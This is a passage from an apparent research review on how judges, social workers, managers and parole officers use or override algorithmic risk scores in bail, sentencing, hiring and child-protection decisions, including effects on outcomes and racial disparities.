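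Their data come from a second randomised trial of the PSA, with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. The judges decided from paper files, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the tool. Without the PSA, they released 18.3% of arrestees without cash bail and disagreed with the tool in 57.7% of cases. With it, they released 23.6% and disagreed in 51.7%. The tool raised agreement by six points, about as much as in Dane County, but in Utah it made the judges more lenient. The same scores can be harsher than the judge in one place and milder in another, which suggests that harshness depends on the local formula and the local judges.

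About 16.2% of Utah arrestees without the PSA and 17.1% with it were rearrested within two years, calculated from the published percentages. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the true increase could be as large as about two percentage points. Someone who puts a high value on sparing one in twenty arrestees cash bail could reasonably consider the PSA a gain, even though crime did not fall.

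Both trials fit Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. That conclusion also draws on quasi-experimental court studies. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (a 2026 trial in university admissions) notes a similar pattern in field studies more generally. Without waiting for the results of its trial, Dane County announced in a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that from January 2020 it would print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody.

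### A score for child protection teams

Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, report a trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to review calls to the child protection hotline. They have only minutes for each family and must all agree on whether to send an investigator. They send one for about 30% of calls.

For families in the treatment group, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for each child. The score predicted whether the agency would place the child in foster care within two years. The chance of placement was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The model used several hundred facts, mostly about the family's past contact with child protection, but not race or the new allegation. Workers could have looked up nearly all of these facts themselves. The model's AUC was 0.76.

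The tool gave a score without a recommendation or reasons. Managers encouraged teams to consult it but trained them not to decide on the score alone. In some cases, the law would not have allowed them to. State law requires an investigation when there is a clear allegation of sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. A child with a long history can score 20, but the team should not send an investigator if the new allegation does not meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect.

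The trial covered 4,681 children over 17 months from November 2020. The researchers randomised households, and any household reported again stayed in its original group. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Investigators did not have access to the tool, so it had to work mainly by influencing which families were investigated.

Grimon and Mills measured harm using hospital records from across the state. The agency's own records would have had the problem of selective labels, because the agency mostly confirms abuse in families it investigates. They counted injuries, emergency admissions and four other kinds of hospital visit that research has linked to maltreatment. They started counting 30 days after the team's decision, to exclude check-ups that an investigator had arranged.

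### Fewer injuries, and how firm the result is

Injury admissions were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score. An index combining all six kinds of visit fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046), about a ninth of the gap between children the agency placed in foster care and other children. The share of families the teams investigated stayed the same.

This is the best evidence so far that algorithmic advice can improve outcomes in a public agency, but it is not very firm. The researchers specified the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not the index that combines them. Several of the six fell significantly only in an analysis they had not planned, which restricted the sample to children from the trial's first year, who had more time in which to have a hospital visit.

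The most striking result is that the score reduced a child's chance of being among the 1% with the most harm by 60% (p = 0.004). If the two halves of the trial were the same size, roughly 13 of these children were in the half with the score and 34 in the half without it. This test was also not in the original plan, and a result that depends on a difference of about twenty children could be very different in another county.

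The 21% fall in injuries also seems large for a tool that only changed which families were investigated. For injuries to fall that much, the added investigations must have prevented a great deal of harm, without much added harm to children whose families were no longer investigated. That is possible if a few children suffer most of the injuries, as the result for the top 1% suggests. But estimates that barely reach statistical significance tend to be too large, so the true effect is probably smaller.

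### Black children and the choice of families

Without the score, teams investigated Black children at much higher rates than other children, even after Grimon and Mills accounted for differences in risk. With the score, teams investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, at rates closer to those for other low-scoring children. The researchers detected no increase in harm, but Black children made up only 3.6% of the sample, or about 170 children across both groups, so a real increase would have been hard to detect.

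Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income were about half as large with the score, but these reductions were not statistically significant. The finding about investigations is more convincing than the finding about harm. The investigations finding contradicts, at least in this office, the fear that a model trained on an agency's past decisions must lead staff to repeat the agency's biases.

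The score helped the teams make better choices about which children to investigate. They shifted investigations towards children who later went to hospital and away from healthier children, but children with high scores got no more investigations or services overall.

Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation by using a language model to compare the notes that the two groups of teams wrote during their discussions. Teams with the score seem to have paid more attention to things that the score left out, such as who lived in the household and whether the family's situation had recently changed. The gains were concentrated in complex cases, including those where the team had expressed uncertainty.

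The researchers suggest that the score summarised the family's history, so workers could focus on the new allegation. A team that sees a score of 18 might stop searching for old reports and ask whether the mother's new partner makes this report different. Teams may also have considered whether a visit would help, which the score did not predict. A family with a long record may already have received every service the county offers, so a first visit to a family with a low score could make more difference.

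The trial randomised access to the score but not what the teams discussed, so it can't show that the change in discussion caused the fall in harm. That explanation still fits the evidence better than automation bias does, because workers who deferred to the tool would have investigated more of the children with high scores. It is also nearly the reverse of what Skitka found in her flight simulator, where an aid's warnings led people to check less.

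Grimon and Mills also claim that the teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, which would be synergy as well as augmentation. The evidence for augmentation comes directly from random assignment. For synergy, they had to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, because a group with no human decisions was legally and practically impossible. They calculated bounds, as Ben-Michael and colleagues did for the PSA, and separately tested whether a rule that forced an investigation above some score would have helped. Both results favoured the teams. Similar rules are used elsewhere. The Allegheny tool that Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) study in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* makes investigation the default for the highest scores.

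### Northampton County

Staff in another trial did follow the score. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which child protection cases need closer scrutiny. Some supervisors' cases came with a risk score alongside the usual records. For children with the highest predicted risk, access to the score led to more foster care placements and more services. Little changed for children with lower scores.

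People also made fewer later reports of maltreatment about children whose supervisors had the score. Baron and colleagues interpret this as better targeting. That may be right, but later reports are a less independent measure than hospital visits. A child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a neighbour or teacher might have reported, so some of the fall could result automatically from the extra placements. Services could instead increase reports, because they bring the family into contact with more professionals who might report a concern.

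How the county got this result also matters. Northampton supervisors placed more high-risk children in foster care, a serious intervention even when justified, whereas the Colorado teams investigated no more families than before. A fall in reports would be a clear success if it reflected less abuse, but much less of one if it mainly reflected children no longer living at home.

Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. This agrees with the Colorado trial, but it does not show that the disparities stayed the same.

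### Why children gained and the bail court did not

| | Dane County | Colorado county | Northampton County |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Cash bail or signature bond | Whether to investigate a family | Which cases need closer scrutiny |
| Who decided | A judge, after hearing both sides | A team of about five | A supervisor |
| Advice | Three scores and a recommendation | A score from 1 to 20 | A risk score |
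| Main outcomes | New crime, missed court, days in jail | Hospital visits | Later maltreatment reports |
| Result | No measurable gain | Less harm | Fewer later reports |

The tools' accuracy may be part of the explanation, and the trials provide some evidence about it. In Colorado, hospital harm rose steadily with the score. In Dane County, people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. But Danser and colleagues could check this only for people who spent at least a day out of jail. If the judge kept the riskiest high scorers in jail, the score would look weaker than it is. The Colorado tool's AUC of 0.76 can't be compared directly with the 0.64 to 0.73 that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite for pretrial tools, because predicting foster care is a different task from predicting missed court dates. Accuracy also can't be the whole explanation,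 since the Colorado teams improved their decisions without following the score more closely.

The *power of the decision* to change outcomes may matter as much. Danser and colleagues estimated that bail affects the behaviour of about one arrestee in twenty. Nobody has made the same estimate for investigations in the child protection trials, but harm fell when teams redirected investigations, which suggests that they make a difference for some children. This explanation has more direct evidence than most of the others, but it applies to crime and missed court dates, not to the judge's error rate.

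*What people would otherwise know* might also explain the difference. Colorado workers could look up nearly everything in the model, and Utah judges could search a defendant's criminal history if they chose to, so the difference may lie in how much work the score saved rather than in whether it supplied new facts. A family's history can run to dozens of reports about several children, and the team has minutes to read it. A criminal record is usually easier to take in, and the Dane County judge also had lawyers to point out what mattered. The Colorado discussion notes suggest that the score saved effort there, but nobody has compared the effort saved in the two settings.

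The idea that teams use advice better than individuals is mostly conjecture. A colleague can ask why a score is high, and in Colorado everyone on the team had to agree. Grimon and Mills found that the score improved equity more in larger teams, but the county did not assign workers to teams at random, so larger teams may have differed in other ways. Northampton's supervisors also seem to have done better with a score, which suggests that a team of five is not essential. Grimon and Mills also point out that the first published analysis of the Dane County trial evaluated only one judge. Another judge might have used the printout better or ignored it.

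The Dane County judge received a recommendation, while the child protection staff received only a score, and no trial has tested whether this difference matters. A judge given a recommendation might agree or disagree and move on, whereas a team given a score has to work out what to do. The Colorado teams' attention to facts outside the model fits this idea, but the Northampton supervisors, who also saw a score, acted on it most for the children with the highest scores. An agency could find out fairly cheaply by printing the recommendation on a random half of its score sheets.

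The outcomes also differ in ways that could make one tool look better than the other. Emergency admissions for children are serious and come from records outside the agency. A missed court date may reflect a forgotten appointment or a lack of transport, and Dane County was using text message reminders more around the time of the trial. These reminders would not bias the comparison between the two groups, but they could reduce the number of missed dates that better bail decisions could prevent.

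Some of the contrast may be chance. The whole Dane County trial had roughly 4,700 cases, about as many as each child protection trial, so its size alone does not explain why it found no clear effect. But its margin of error for new crime was about 2.5 percentage points, half the largest reduction that perfect advice could have achieved. A rough calculation puts the printout's effect on new crime between a fall of 0.03 standard deviations and a rise of 0.08. The Colorado estimate for child harm ranges from almost no fall to a fall of about 0.10 standard deviations. The two ranges overlap slightly, so a small benefit in both places is still possible.

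## What records show when judges and managers override the algorithm

Court records cover dozens of judges over several years, so researchers can use them to compare how well individual judges override an algorithm. Randomised trials cover few decision-makers, and the first analysis of the Dane County trial covered only one judge.

In the best-known study of bail records, Kleinberg and colleagues simulated what would have happened if an algorithm had decided whom to jail instead of the judges. The study did not involve advice, but two studies of judges who did receive it quote the results: Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) and Stevenson and Doleac's *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2019). The algorithm could have cut the jail population by 42% with no more crime, or crime by up to 24% with no more people in jail. A key problem seemed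 to be that judges responded to noise "as if it were signal".

These figures compare unaided judges with the algorithm alone. Judges who receive a score can ignore it, so the simulated gain is what a court could get if judges followed every recommendation and cared only about the predicted outcome. The actual gain depends on which recommendations they override.

### Comparing each judge with the algorithm

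Angelova and colleagues (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) examined overrides in a large mid-Atlantic city, where 62 judges handled 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. For each case, the judges had a report with two risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The algorithm recommended detention for the 16% of defendants with the highest score for new crime. Judges overrode 54% of the recommendations to detain and 12% of the recommendations to release.

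The researchers compared each judge's decisions with the algorithm's, setting the algorithm to release the same share of defendants as the judge. They used other judges' cases to estimate how the people the judge detained would have behaved if released.

In an invented example, a judge releases 800 of 1,000 defendants, and 136 of the 800 (17%) commit misconduct, meaning they miss court or get rearrested. At the same release rate, the algorithm would release the 800 with the lowest risk scores. The court assigns cases almost at random among judges who work the same shifts, so the judge's colleagues see a similar mix of low scorers. When colleagues release 80% of the low scorers, 12% of those released commit misconduct. When they release 90%, 13% do. Extending this trend to 100% gives an estimated 14%, or 112 of the algorithm's 800. The judge's overrides therefore led to 24 more cases of misconduct,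 an increase of three percentage points.

The method depends on extending that line correctly. In this city the extension was short because many judges released nearly all the low scorers. The results barely changed when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants.

### Overrides that were no better than chance

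On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that 69% of the judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random.

Some of these estimates are more certain than others. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.4 to 3.4 points for the average effect, starts at about 78% for the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm, and runs from about 42% to 97% for the share who did worse than chance. Most judges would probably have done better by flipping a coin, but the last interval includes values below 50%.

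The comparison with chance also suggests that the defendants judges kept in jail were less risky than those they released. Among released defendants, 15.9% missed court or got rearrested, but the researchers estimate that only 14.7% would have done so if the judges had released everyone. A rough calculation from these figures gives a risk of about 9% for the 17% of defendants who stayed in jail. But the margin of error is about 12 points in either direction, so the people in jail could also have been slightly riskier.

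All these judges had seen the algorithm's advice, so the study tests for synergy, which about one judge in ten achieved. The study can't show whether the advice improved their decisions, because nobody knows how they would have decided without it. The judges did respond to the advice, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detain.

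The law in this city tells bail judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new arrests, so other aims are less likely to explain these results. Even when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, since judges could care more about violent crime than about missed court dates, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among defendants of equal risk, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness.

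### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and at similar scores. The two groups did not differ significantly in experience, gender, race, political affiliation or legal training. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but this may be due to chance, because it was the only significant result among eight characteristics and was only just significant.

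The better and weaker judges seem to differ in how they use private information. To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The two models performed about equally well. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, which suggests that their private information helped them, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs.

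Some of that extra information was in the report. Weaker judges were less willing than better ones to release people with no phone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact strongly predicted misconduct. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones reported giving less weight to race, and more to mental health, drug use and money, than the weaker ones did.

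Weaker judges also seem to react to events unrelated to the case before them. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, judges released other defendants at a rate 5.4 percentage points lower over their next four shifts. The drop was 5.6 points among weaker judges, while better judges showed no drop. Release rates fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and hardly at all for white ones. They were back to normal by the fourth shift. The researchers see this as an overreaction to a vivid event. Albright points out that it could also be caution, if such a crime brings more public scrutiny of lenient judges.

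The better judges may have influenced defendants' behaviour as well as predicting it better. They were 13 points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to set drug or alcohol conditions, while weaker judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail. If supervision and treatment keep people out of trouble, the method counts that effect as skill at prediction. A court that wanted to copy these judges would need to know how much of their advantage came from these conditions, because ordering more supervision is much easier than teaching judgement.

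Judges who did better in the first half of their cases tended to do better in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. But most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, so a court that wanted to let only its best judges override the algorithm would have trouble choosing them. The researchers counted judges as "high-skill" unless there was at least a 90% chance that they did worse than the algorithm, so that group probably includes some who did worse.

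### A recommendation that added no new prediction

The mid-Atlantic judges received scores and a recommendation together, so their records can't fully separate the effects of the two. Kentucky introduced them at different times. A court officer there would telephone a judge within a day of an arrest and describe the case, and the judge would set bail in a few minutes. The officer could also report a risk level from a checklist of 12 questions, which *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces. A pending case added 7 points, for example, and a prior misdemeanour conviction added 2. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high, and judges heard only the level.

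In June 2011, a state law began to recommend release without money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for those at high risk, and the checklist stayed the same. Before then, judges had granted release without money bail in only about a third of cases, although about 90% of defendants were at low or moderate risk. Judges could override the new recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

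Albright analysed about 131,000 cases from before and after the law. Lenient decisions for defendants at low and moderate risk rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, with no similar rise for those at high risk. But the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. To separate the two changes, Albright compared defendants just above and just below each cutoff.

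| Cutoff | Extra lenient decisions just below the cutoff, before the law | After the law |
|---|---|---|
| Low and moderate risk (5 and 6 points) | 7.9 points | 9.9 points |
| Moderate and high risk (13 and 14 points) | 6.5 points | 12.7 points |

After the law, people on both sides of the upper row's cutoff got the same recommendation, so the gap in their rates of lenient decisions reflects only the risk level. That gap was 80% as large before the law as after it, which suggests that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. At the other cutoff, the gap grew by 6.2 percentage points. Judges using the levels for the first time could account for at most 1.6 of these, so the recommendation accounts for 4.6 to 6.2. Since 16% of people with a risk score of 14 got a lenient decision, the recommendation raised lenient decisions near the cutoff by 30% to 40%.

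That range allows for uncertainty about who used the levels but not for sampling error, and the real uncertainty is larger because the records from before the law cover less than three months. Decisions about people arrested for misdemeanours who scored no points also support the result. These people were obviously low risk, so judges learned nothing new from the label, but lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

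### Whether judges were avoiding blame

Albright's explanation is that judges are pushed towards harshness because only some of their mistakes are visible. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can prove that it was unnecessary to set bail that a harmless person can't pay. When the law recommends release, the legislature takes some of the blame for a bad outcome, so leniency becomes safer for the judge.

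Suppose a judge would face 10 units of criticism if a released defendant committed a crime, and setting money bail has an expected downside of 1 unit because the defendant may end up in jail. The judge then releases defendants without money bail if their chance of committing a crime is below 10%. If the recommendation halves the criticism, the threshold rises to 20%, even though the judge's estimate of each defendant's risk has not changed.

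The Kentucky data are good evidence against the idea that the recommendation worked by telling judges more about risk, but weaker evidence that blame explains its effect, because other explanations also fit. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because it was part of a state law and they thought they should defer to the legislature. Others may have found it easier to agree than to give a reason for disagreeing. Albright's summary for the Minneapolis Fed describes the result as consistent with a change in "the cost of certain decisions", which could include effort as well as blame.

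Blame alone also doesn't easily explain what happened later. Stevenson (2018) studied the same law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, using more than a million Kentucky cases. The law changed how judges set bail but only slightly increased the number of people released, and missed court dates and pretrial crime also rose. The changes then eroded as judges returned to their old habits. According to The Intercept (2020), release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the first months, but more than half of that gain was gone by the start of 2016.

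If judges changed their decisions because the recommendation protected them from blame, the effect should have lasted, since the recommendation presumably gave them as much protection in 2016 as in 2011. The effect may have faded because judges found that the public blamed them anyway. Kentucky also replaced this checklist in mid-2013, which may have contributed to the decline.

A better test would change how much judges have to fear from a mistake while keeping the advice the same. Elections come close to doing this, and 87% of American state judges will face voters at some point, according to the University of Chicago Center for Effective Government. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail decisions by 55 judges, 17 of whom were up for re-election in 2017. Just before the election, those 17 became much more likely to follow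 recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

This fits the blame explanation, since an opponent could easily attack a judge who released someone against the algorithm's recommendation. Albright describes such an attack on a prosecutor in Milwaukee, who faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail killed someone. Critics pointed out that the bail had not matched the risk assessment. But judges might get tougher on risky defendants before an election even without an algorithm, which would produce the same pattern. Ruling this out would require comparing these defendants with equally risky ones for whom judges saw no recommendation.

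Judges may also use scores to defend decisions they want to make for other reasons. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), an interview study in four large American criminal courts, found that judges selectively cited risk scores to justify punitive decisions that eased pressure from heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny. When a judge cites a high score and detains someone, the score may therefore not have influenced the decision.

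There is strong evidence that recommendations can change decisions without adding information. Avoiding blame is a plausible reason, but no study has yet separated it from deference to the law or from convenience.

### Mercy for the young in Virginia

Bail judges are supposed to consider only risk, but sentencing judges have other aims, and in Virginia they often overrode recommendations based on risk. In the early 2000s, the state began to recommend alternatives to jail or prison for nonviolent offenders with low risk scores. Stevenson and Doleac found that the recommendations made judges more lenient towards these offenders. Those just below the cutoff were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one.

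The scores changed who went to jail but not how many people did. If judges had used them to jail riskier people, reoffending should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. They found that jail reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing, which counts against the explanation that jail made high-risk offenders worse and cancelled out the benefit. Part of the reason may be that reoffending is hard to predict. Even the best model they could build explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, though it could still sort many offenders by risk.

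Judges also departed from the tool's scores for young people. Youth is one of the best predictors of crime, so the tool gave young offenders high scores. Relative to older offenders, its introduction raised their chance of jail or prison by 4 percentage points and their sentences by 12%. If judges had followed every recommendation, the relative increases would have been 15 points and 53%.

These overrides were not necessarily mistakes. Courts have long been lenient to young people because they seem less to blame, and a judge can agree that a nineteen-year-old is likely to reoffend and still choose a shorter sentence. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier simulations probably overstated judges' errors by treating such choices as bad predictions, and they expect the same reluctance to jail young people in bail decisions. But this reluctance can't fully explain the results in the mid-Atlantic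 city, because most judges there did worse than the algorithm even when Angelova and colleagues compared only defendants of similar age.

Virginia's judges were also more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores, and Black defendants had higher scores on average. Stevenson and Doleac detected no change in racial disparities across the state, but they couldn't rule out a moderate increase in the gap in sentence length. In the courts that responded most to the scores, the racial gap grew.

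Albright's 2024 version of the paper reports that Black defendants in Kentucky gained less from the lenient recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mostly because judges in areas with more Black defendants were less likely to follow it. Giving the same recommendation for defendants with the same score can therefore widen a racial gap across a state, even if each judge applies it evenly.

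Virginia's tool for sex offenders lowered their sentences overall, even though it allowed longer sentences for those with high scores and made no provision for shorter ones. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges a "political shield" for leniency, which is close to Albright's explanation for Kentucky. They did not test this, but judges they interviewed mentioned that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than jailing someone who would not have reoffended.

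As in Kentucky, the influence of the scores seems to have faded. Stevenson and Doleac take the decline as a sign that judges did not find the scores useful. *Judging Risk*, a study by Garrett and Monahan, found that Virginia judges varied greatly in how they used the scores and disagreed about whether to use them.

### Hiring managers and parole officers

Overrides seem to do harm in hiring too. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found that managers who overrode an algorithm more often ended up with worse hires. Among the mid-Atlantic judges, however, override rates were unrelated to skill. Managers who override often may be following personal preferences, or they may have harder jobs to fill. The second explanation is less of a concern with judges because the court assigns their cases almost at random. An employer might reasonably investigate a manager with many overrides,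 but a court would learn little about its judges' skill by ranking them on override rate.

Parole officers' overrides in Georgia seem to be a counterexample. A tool there scores each parolee from 1 to 10 and recommends one of three levels of supervision. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied 8,352 parolees with scores near the cutoffs between levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than the tool recommended for 1,254 of them and looser supervision for 941. Assamidanov and Powell found that stricter overrides reduced reoffending and looser ones had no significant effect. They see this as evidence for balancing officers' judgement with the algorithm.

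The result is encouraging about supervision but provides little evidence about officers' judgement. If closer supervision prevents crime, stricter overrides would reduce reoffending even if officers picked parolees at random. To show that officers chose well, the study would have to find that closer supervision helped the parolees they chose more than it would have helped others with the same scores. Stricter supervision also takes time that could have gone to someone else.

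### Why the algorithm won in one court and lost in another

The mid-Atlantic study and the Dane County trial covered different questions in different courts, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. In Dane County, relying on the tool alone would have led to more needless cash bail than the judge imposed, with no clear reduction in crime.

| | Dane County | Mid-Atlantic city |
|---|---|---|
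| Tool | Public Safety Assessment with a county formula | Points system built and updated on local defendants |
| Decision-makers | One judge | 62 judges |
| Cases | 1,891 | 37,855 |
| When the judge decided | At a hearing with lawyers for both sides | Usually before a hearing of under five minutes |
| Algorithm compared with | The judge without advice | Judges with advice |
| Algorithm's strictness | Set by the county, and harsher than the judge | Matched to each judge's release rate |
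| Errors counted | Misconduct after release, and needless cash bail | Misconduct among those released |

The difference in strictness could reverse the result by itself. Suppose 150 of 1,000 arrestees would commit a crime if released. A judge releases 750 people, of whom 100 commit a crime, and needlessly holds 200 of the other 250, which makes 300 errors. A tool with a stricter cutoff releases only 635. Of these, 70 commit a crime, but the tool needlessly holds 285 people, so it makes 355 errors and looks worse than the judge. With a looser cutoff, the tool still ranks people in the same order but also releases 750. If 90 of them commit a crime, it needlessly holds 190 and makes 280 errors, fewer than the judge.

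Dane County's tool may also have been weaker than the mid-Atlantic points system. Replacing the points system with a modern machine learning model that Angelova and colleagues built for comparison would have reduced misconduct by only another 0.4 percentage points.

The Dane County judge probably also had more private information than the mid-Atlantic judges, who mostly decided from a report, at hearings that prosecutors almost never attended. And if one judge in ten can beat a good algorithm, the Dane County judge may have been one of them.

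## Records, interviews and case reports from welfare agencies

Court records show how often judges overrode an algorithm, but not what judges do when a fault makes its advice wrong. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault caused the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to show child protection staff incorrect risk scores, and researchers later worked out what the scores should have been. The county also let researchers watch and interview its staff, which has made the tool one of the best-studied systems of its kind.

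### What a call screener sees

State law requires an investigation when a caller alleges abuse. Most calls allege neglect instead, and for these a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. Before August 2016, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues, screeners could look up a family's history in the county's linked records, but they had little guidance on how to use it, and the county could not check whether they had looked. Screeners almost never learned how a case turned out.

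The tool condenses those records into a score from 1 to 20. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), the developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 past reports and 800 recorded facts. It predicted whether someone would report each child again and whether the child would enter foster care. Screeners saw only the highest score across both predictions and all the children. A 17 could mean that a baby was likely to enter foster care or that someone was likely to report her teenage brother again. The county later stopped using the prediction about repeat reports because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

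A foster care score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" flag, but staff could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that screeners made their recommendation before running the tool, and that supervisors then saw the score with the report. The score may therefore have influenced supervisors more than screeners, and investigators never saw it.

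### When the score was wrong

The fault made some database queries return zero, so the model could receive a count of zero earlier reports for a family that had several. Most scores were still right or nearly right. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw with the recalculated scores for 11,802 reports.

Staff responded to the tool. They investigated about 45% of all reports both before and after its introduction, but among reports that qualified for the flag, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%. But staff did not rely on the score alone. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was lower than it should have been, compared with around 30% of the others. Investigators then accepted for services more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared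 with 15% of the others.

This is good evidence that staff found risks that the displayed score missed, but they may not have noticed that the score was wrong. A screener who never looked at the score would also investigate riskier families more often than other families with the same score. In a longer version of the study, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found that the errors were not random, because the facts of a case partly predicted how wrong its score would be. Some recalculated scores may also include information that nobody had when the call came in, such as a corrected record of who had harmed the child, though the researchers expect this to matter less.

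The evidence on scores that were too high is less reassuring. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated 66% of flagged reports overall and 57% of those flagged by mistake, so they seem to have caught some of the errors. But when Fogliato and colleagues compared mistakenly flagged reports with similar unflagged ones, the flag seemed to make an investigation more likely, and these investigations led to services less often. Both results can be true if staff only partly resist mistaken flags. The second result rests on just 41 mistakenly flagged reports, so it is at most weak evidence of automation bias. It is plausible, though, because screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close a flagged report but not to recommend investigating a family with a low score.

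Staff could still open the original records, and many had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than senior workers' did. Senior workers were also far more likely to recommend an investigation at the same score, so their independence did not necessarily make them more accurate. An agency with high turnover will gradually lose the people who know how to decide without a score, so the findings from 2016 and 2017 may not describe its staff ten years later.

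### Four estimates of the racial gap

Cheng and colleagues asked what would have happened if the tool had decided alone. After they published their results, the county sent them corrected data, which they analysed in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022). The table shows how many percentage points higher the investigation rate was for Black children or their families than for others, calculated from the published rates.

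| Analysis | Staff before the tool | Staff with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | 11.3 | 9.0 | 20.0 |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | Not estimated |

In all three analyses that include the tool alone, it would have produced a wider gap than staff did with its help. Part of the difference in the first two rows comes from a difference in strictness, as in the Dane County trial. Cheng and colleagues assumed that using the tool alone would mean investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. In the corrected data, that is 58% of children, while staff investigated about 47% of the Black and white children. Fogliato and colleagues instead set the tool to select the same share of reports for investigation as staff did. The tool's gap was still wider than the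 staff's, but by about 6 points instead of 11.

The gap was smaller because staff relied on other information as well as the score, such as what the caller said. Fogliato and colleagues found that staff responded to the score itself in much the same way whatever the child's race. Rittenhouse and colleagues call the comparison with the tool alone purely theoretical, since the county never meant to use the tool without staff. For a county deciding whether to adopt such a tool, the comparison with staff before its introduction is more useful.

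On that comparison, Fogliato and colleagues found no change in the gap, while Rittenhouse and colleagues found that it fell by 3.3 points, or nearly a third. The first result does not rule out a fall of that size, because the study covered only three years of reports and had a wide margin of error. Rittenhouse and colleagues used almost ten years of reports. They found the largest narrowing, 6 points, among those with the highest scores, where the default was to investigate. Fogliato and colleagues' estimate for the same group also shows a narrowing, but it is not statistically significant.

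The larger study also has limitations. Two of its three authors disclose that they built the tool. Its result for investigations comes from a before-and-after comparison, so other efforts to reduce disparities at the time could have contributed. For foster care, the study had a comparison group of abuse reports that the law already required staff to investigate, which the tool could not affect. The racial gap in removals from home fell by 1.7 points, about half its earlier size, but the drop was significant only at the 10% level.

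The gap between Black and white families can narrow because the agency investigates fewer Black families or more white ones. The pattern in Allegheny suggests that the tool disproportionately added high-risk white families to those investigated. The share of reports that staff closed but that were followed by a foster care placement within six months fell from 1.50% to 1.17% for white families and from 3.02% to 2.70% for Black families. Rittenhouse and colleagues interpret this as fewer missed cases of severe maltreatment. This is probably right, but the agency and the courts decide on foster care placements, so a placement is weaker evidence of harm than the hospital records in the Colorado trial.

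The corrected data also reversed a finding about accuracy. In Cheng and colleagues' first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and staff with the tool for 46.5%. In the second, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. The researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which was more accurate. An apparent rise of about ten percentage points in the share of children investigated after the tool's introduction also disappeared. Changing which reports were excluded was enough to reverse the accuracy result, which is a reason for caution about administrative records in general.

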